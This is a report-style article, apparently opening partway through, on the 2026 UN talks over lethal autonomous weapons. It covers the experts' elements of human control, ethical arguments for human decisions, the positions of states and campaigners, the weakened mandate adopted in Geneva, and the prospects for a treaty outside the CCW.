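| Limits on use | Tight enough for the user to foresee the effects | A time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend | Appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
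| Intervention | Possible in time to prevent harm | Necessary only for operator-supervised weapons, though engineers must be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves | Ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon where feasible |
| Responsibility | An identifiable person | Everyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon | A responsible human chain of command; nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine |
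| People as targets | Many advocates would ban this | No ban, but no exemption from senior review for defensive weapons that do this | No ban |
| Legal force | Advocates want a treaty | Department policy | None |

The experts' elements are closer to the US standard than to meaningful human control. Each army can decide how much control is enough, because the elements use words such as "appropriate" and "feasible". An army that sent out a drone with no radio link could argue that deactivating it in flight was not feasible. The elements go further than the directive in one respect, by including target types and the scale of an operation among the things to limit.

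The experts also exclude a weapon from their definition if the person who plans or carries out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The definition would therefore exclude a homing missile fired at a chosen radar, and a Ukrainian drone after its pilot has locked onto a truck. It would cover Harpy, because nobody chooses the particular radar it attacks. It would presumably exclude Lavender and Maven, because they don't fire anything.

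Earlier drafts were stricter. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the parts of the July draft that it wanted to keep. Under one, the chain of command would ensure that a human could assess ethical considerations as well as legal duties. Under another, only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission. The Red Cross considered it essential to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. 日本時事新聞 reports, citing the Red Cross, that this ban had wide support but was left out of the final version.

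American and Russian negotiators removed some of the safeguards, including provisions on ethics and oversight, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The article relays a Washington Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria's delegate complained at the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

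In den Bosch removed one paragraph himself. On 3 September he told delegates that some of them would not accept the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the exchange. Switzerland called the text that remained that day a minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it. The experts made more changes before they adopted the text.

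Governments also disagree about what the final wording means. Türkiye said for the record that it did not read "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard, according to a United Nations transcript. The elements are still useful because Russia, the United States and China all accepted a list of the kinds of limits human control involves. Later negotiators can argue about how strict each limit should be instead of whether it belongs on the list.

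### Arguments for a human decision

Advocates of human control doubt that a calculation can replace the judgments the law requires, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. Circumstances can change within minutes, and no two attacks present quite the same choice.

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin replied in a 2009 book that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait for clearer evidence while under fire, and it doesn't seek revenge. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor," software that would block any attack that broke the rules.

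Arkin is right to compare machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. But his evidence concerns frightened and angry troops on the ground, and a drone pilot several kilometers away is in much less danger. He also presented his claim as a future possibility, and no published field trial has tested it.

Armies could require a person to approve each attack and still let software, called a governor, block it. Two checks should stop more bad attacks than one, unless the person comes to assume that the software will catch everything. This arrangement also wouldn't work for a ship's crew with ten seconds to respond.

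Some soldiers have described sparing people whom the law let them kill. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, recalls in *Army of None* that a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team in Afghanistan with some goats, scouting for Taliban fighters. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed his team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it.

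These accounts show that a weapon could follow the law and still kill someone a decent soldier would spare. Engineers could program it never to attack children, but they could hardly list every reason for mercy in advance. But the accounts are a selective sample, because soldiers who killed out of anger have less reason to publish their stories.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a separate concern, accountability, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a machine that learns from experience and bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, its commander did not order the attack, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He compares it to using child soldiers, who act with some independence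 but cannot bear full responsibility.

The usual reply to Sparrow's argument is that the commander remains responsible for sending the weapon, just as an officer is responsible for firing artillery near a village. This works well for a Phalanx gun, because its crew can largely predict what it will do. It is less convincing for a weapon that keeps learning after its tests. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court might not convict a commander who had reasonably trusted the test results. The argument therefore supports a ban on unpredictable weapons more than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

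Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that UN discussion of autonomous weapons began with a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's expert on unlawful killings. Heyns called on governments to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. His main objection was based on dignity. He argued that a person should have to weigh the loss of each life, which a machine cannot appreciate.

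Critics point out that nobody considers the victims of an artillery barrage individually either, and that a bad human decision is just as fatal. Ordinary warfare does fall far short of the individual consideration Heyns wanted, but that is a weak reason to move further away from it, especially with a weapon that identifies people by their shape or heat. His argument applies much less to a weapon that attacks an uncrewed radar.

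### What governments and campaigners want

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a similar distinction between people and objects. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC's reasons include the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers and the risk that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

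The Red Cross would restrict other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These remain military targets, but an army might use a civilian bus to move troops in the morning and return it to ordinary passengers by the afternoon. A weapon still searching for the bus would kill civilians if it attacked then. Together, the two rules would allow Harpy to attack military radars but prohibit attacks like the one reported near Bakhmut.

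In August, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line," the autonomous targeting of people. Al-Monitor (2026) reported at the time that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed that a fully autonomous weapon had been used directly against people.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that covers a wider range of weapons and keeps "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told the experts that a broad definition was necessary to reject "the automation of killing." A year later, the campaign counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 CCW members, just over half of the CCW's membership.

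The United States prefers a document that is not legally binding. In a working paper dated 4 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarizes, US officials argue that governments could revise such a document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. They add that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. US diplomats also voted against a broader 2025 resolution on military AI because they thought it could lead to a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

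The need for revision is a difficulty mainly for a treaty's technical details. A software test specified in 2028, for example, might be out of date by 2030. Diplomats could put these details in an annex that is easier to amend. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not become obsolete when the software improved.

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He called human control "an important element" in complying with the law but said each state should decide what form it takes. That would let a government describe almost any arrangement as human control.

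China has been less consistent. At the same meeting, its delegate supported continuing to develop rules within the CCW. In earlier papers, from 2018 and 2022, China favored prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they kill, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, have indiscriminate effects and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, and a ban that required all five would not cover Harpy, which doesn't learn, and would leave China free to build most of the weapons under debate.

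Israel has long told the experts that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that autonomy can help armed forces comply with it. Its position resembles the American one.

On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution that called on CCW members to begin negotiating an instrument. 日本時事新聞 reports that Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it and China abstained.

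An instrument need not be binding, so not all of the 163 states endorsed a treaty. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 states supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. Many of the states that voted do not belong to the CCW.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The General Assembly decides by majority, but CCW members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The consensus rule keeps the major military powers in the talks because they know nobody can outvote them. It also lets a government that opposes an agreement insist on wording too vague to change anything.

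The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

Most of the public detail about the last night comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the hallways. He writes that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, however, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed words.

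On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol," a term that hardly anyone could explain. Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night, proposing first a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would be presumed to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was a call for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions."

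Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions." By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate," and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to "negotiate," according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Yeni Şafak gives the new word as "develop," probably because the French *élaborer* can mean either.

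The change of verb may matter less than it seemed to in the night's argument. In 2019, the General Assembly adopted a Russian-backed resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention. The loss of the word "protocol" is more serious, because the experts could now spend two years on a text without agreeing what kind of document it is.

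### What the experts have to do by 2028

According to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted version, the final document directs the Group of Governmental Experts to write an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature." The instrument is to specify which humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development. In their report, they must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

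| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil and five others | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft by Peru's ambassador, who chaired the committee on these weapons | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

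The new mandate goes further than the last one by requiring the experts to turn the elements they formulated into a complete text. But they have 20 days of meetings to do it, compared with the 30 they needed for the elements, and they must also settle the legal question they have avoided so far. Their recommendation also requires consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

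Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules concluded by the end of 2026.

The experts' meetings cost little by military standards. 日本時事新聞 gives an estimate of $348,700 for ten days, about the price of 120 of the US Army's small drones. The conference also approved one more full-time post in the unit that supports the convention. The shortage of meeting days is therefore more a political choice than a financial one.

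### A treaty outside the convention

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on antipersonnel mines negotiated a separate treaty in 1997 after CCW members failed to agree on one, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Neither treaty needed the consent of the United States or Russia, which have not joined either one.

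A separate treaty could contain the bans that the experts dropped, and no single country could block its supporters from writing it. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that moving the issue to another forum would be counterproductive. Russia has an interest in keeping the issue where it can block a decision, but his objection has some merit, because a ban that binds Austria and New Zealand but not Russia, China, Israel or the United States would leave out most of the weapons described in the earlier cases.

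Treaties can influence countries that stay outside them, because manufacturers lose customers and allies object to fighting alongside a banned weapon. This influence weakens when governments feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines because they feared a Russian attack. A government that expects heavy jamming could similarly argue that it needs drones that select their own targets.

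The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a more encouraging precedent, because states banned the weapon before any army had used it in war. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, including the United States, Russia and China. But few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas many are already buying autonomous drones. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people may be the closest equivalent still available, because most autonomous weapons in service are meant to attack objects, so armies would have less to give up.
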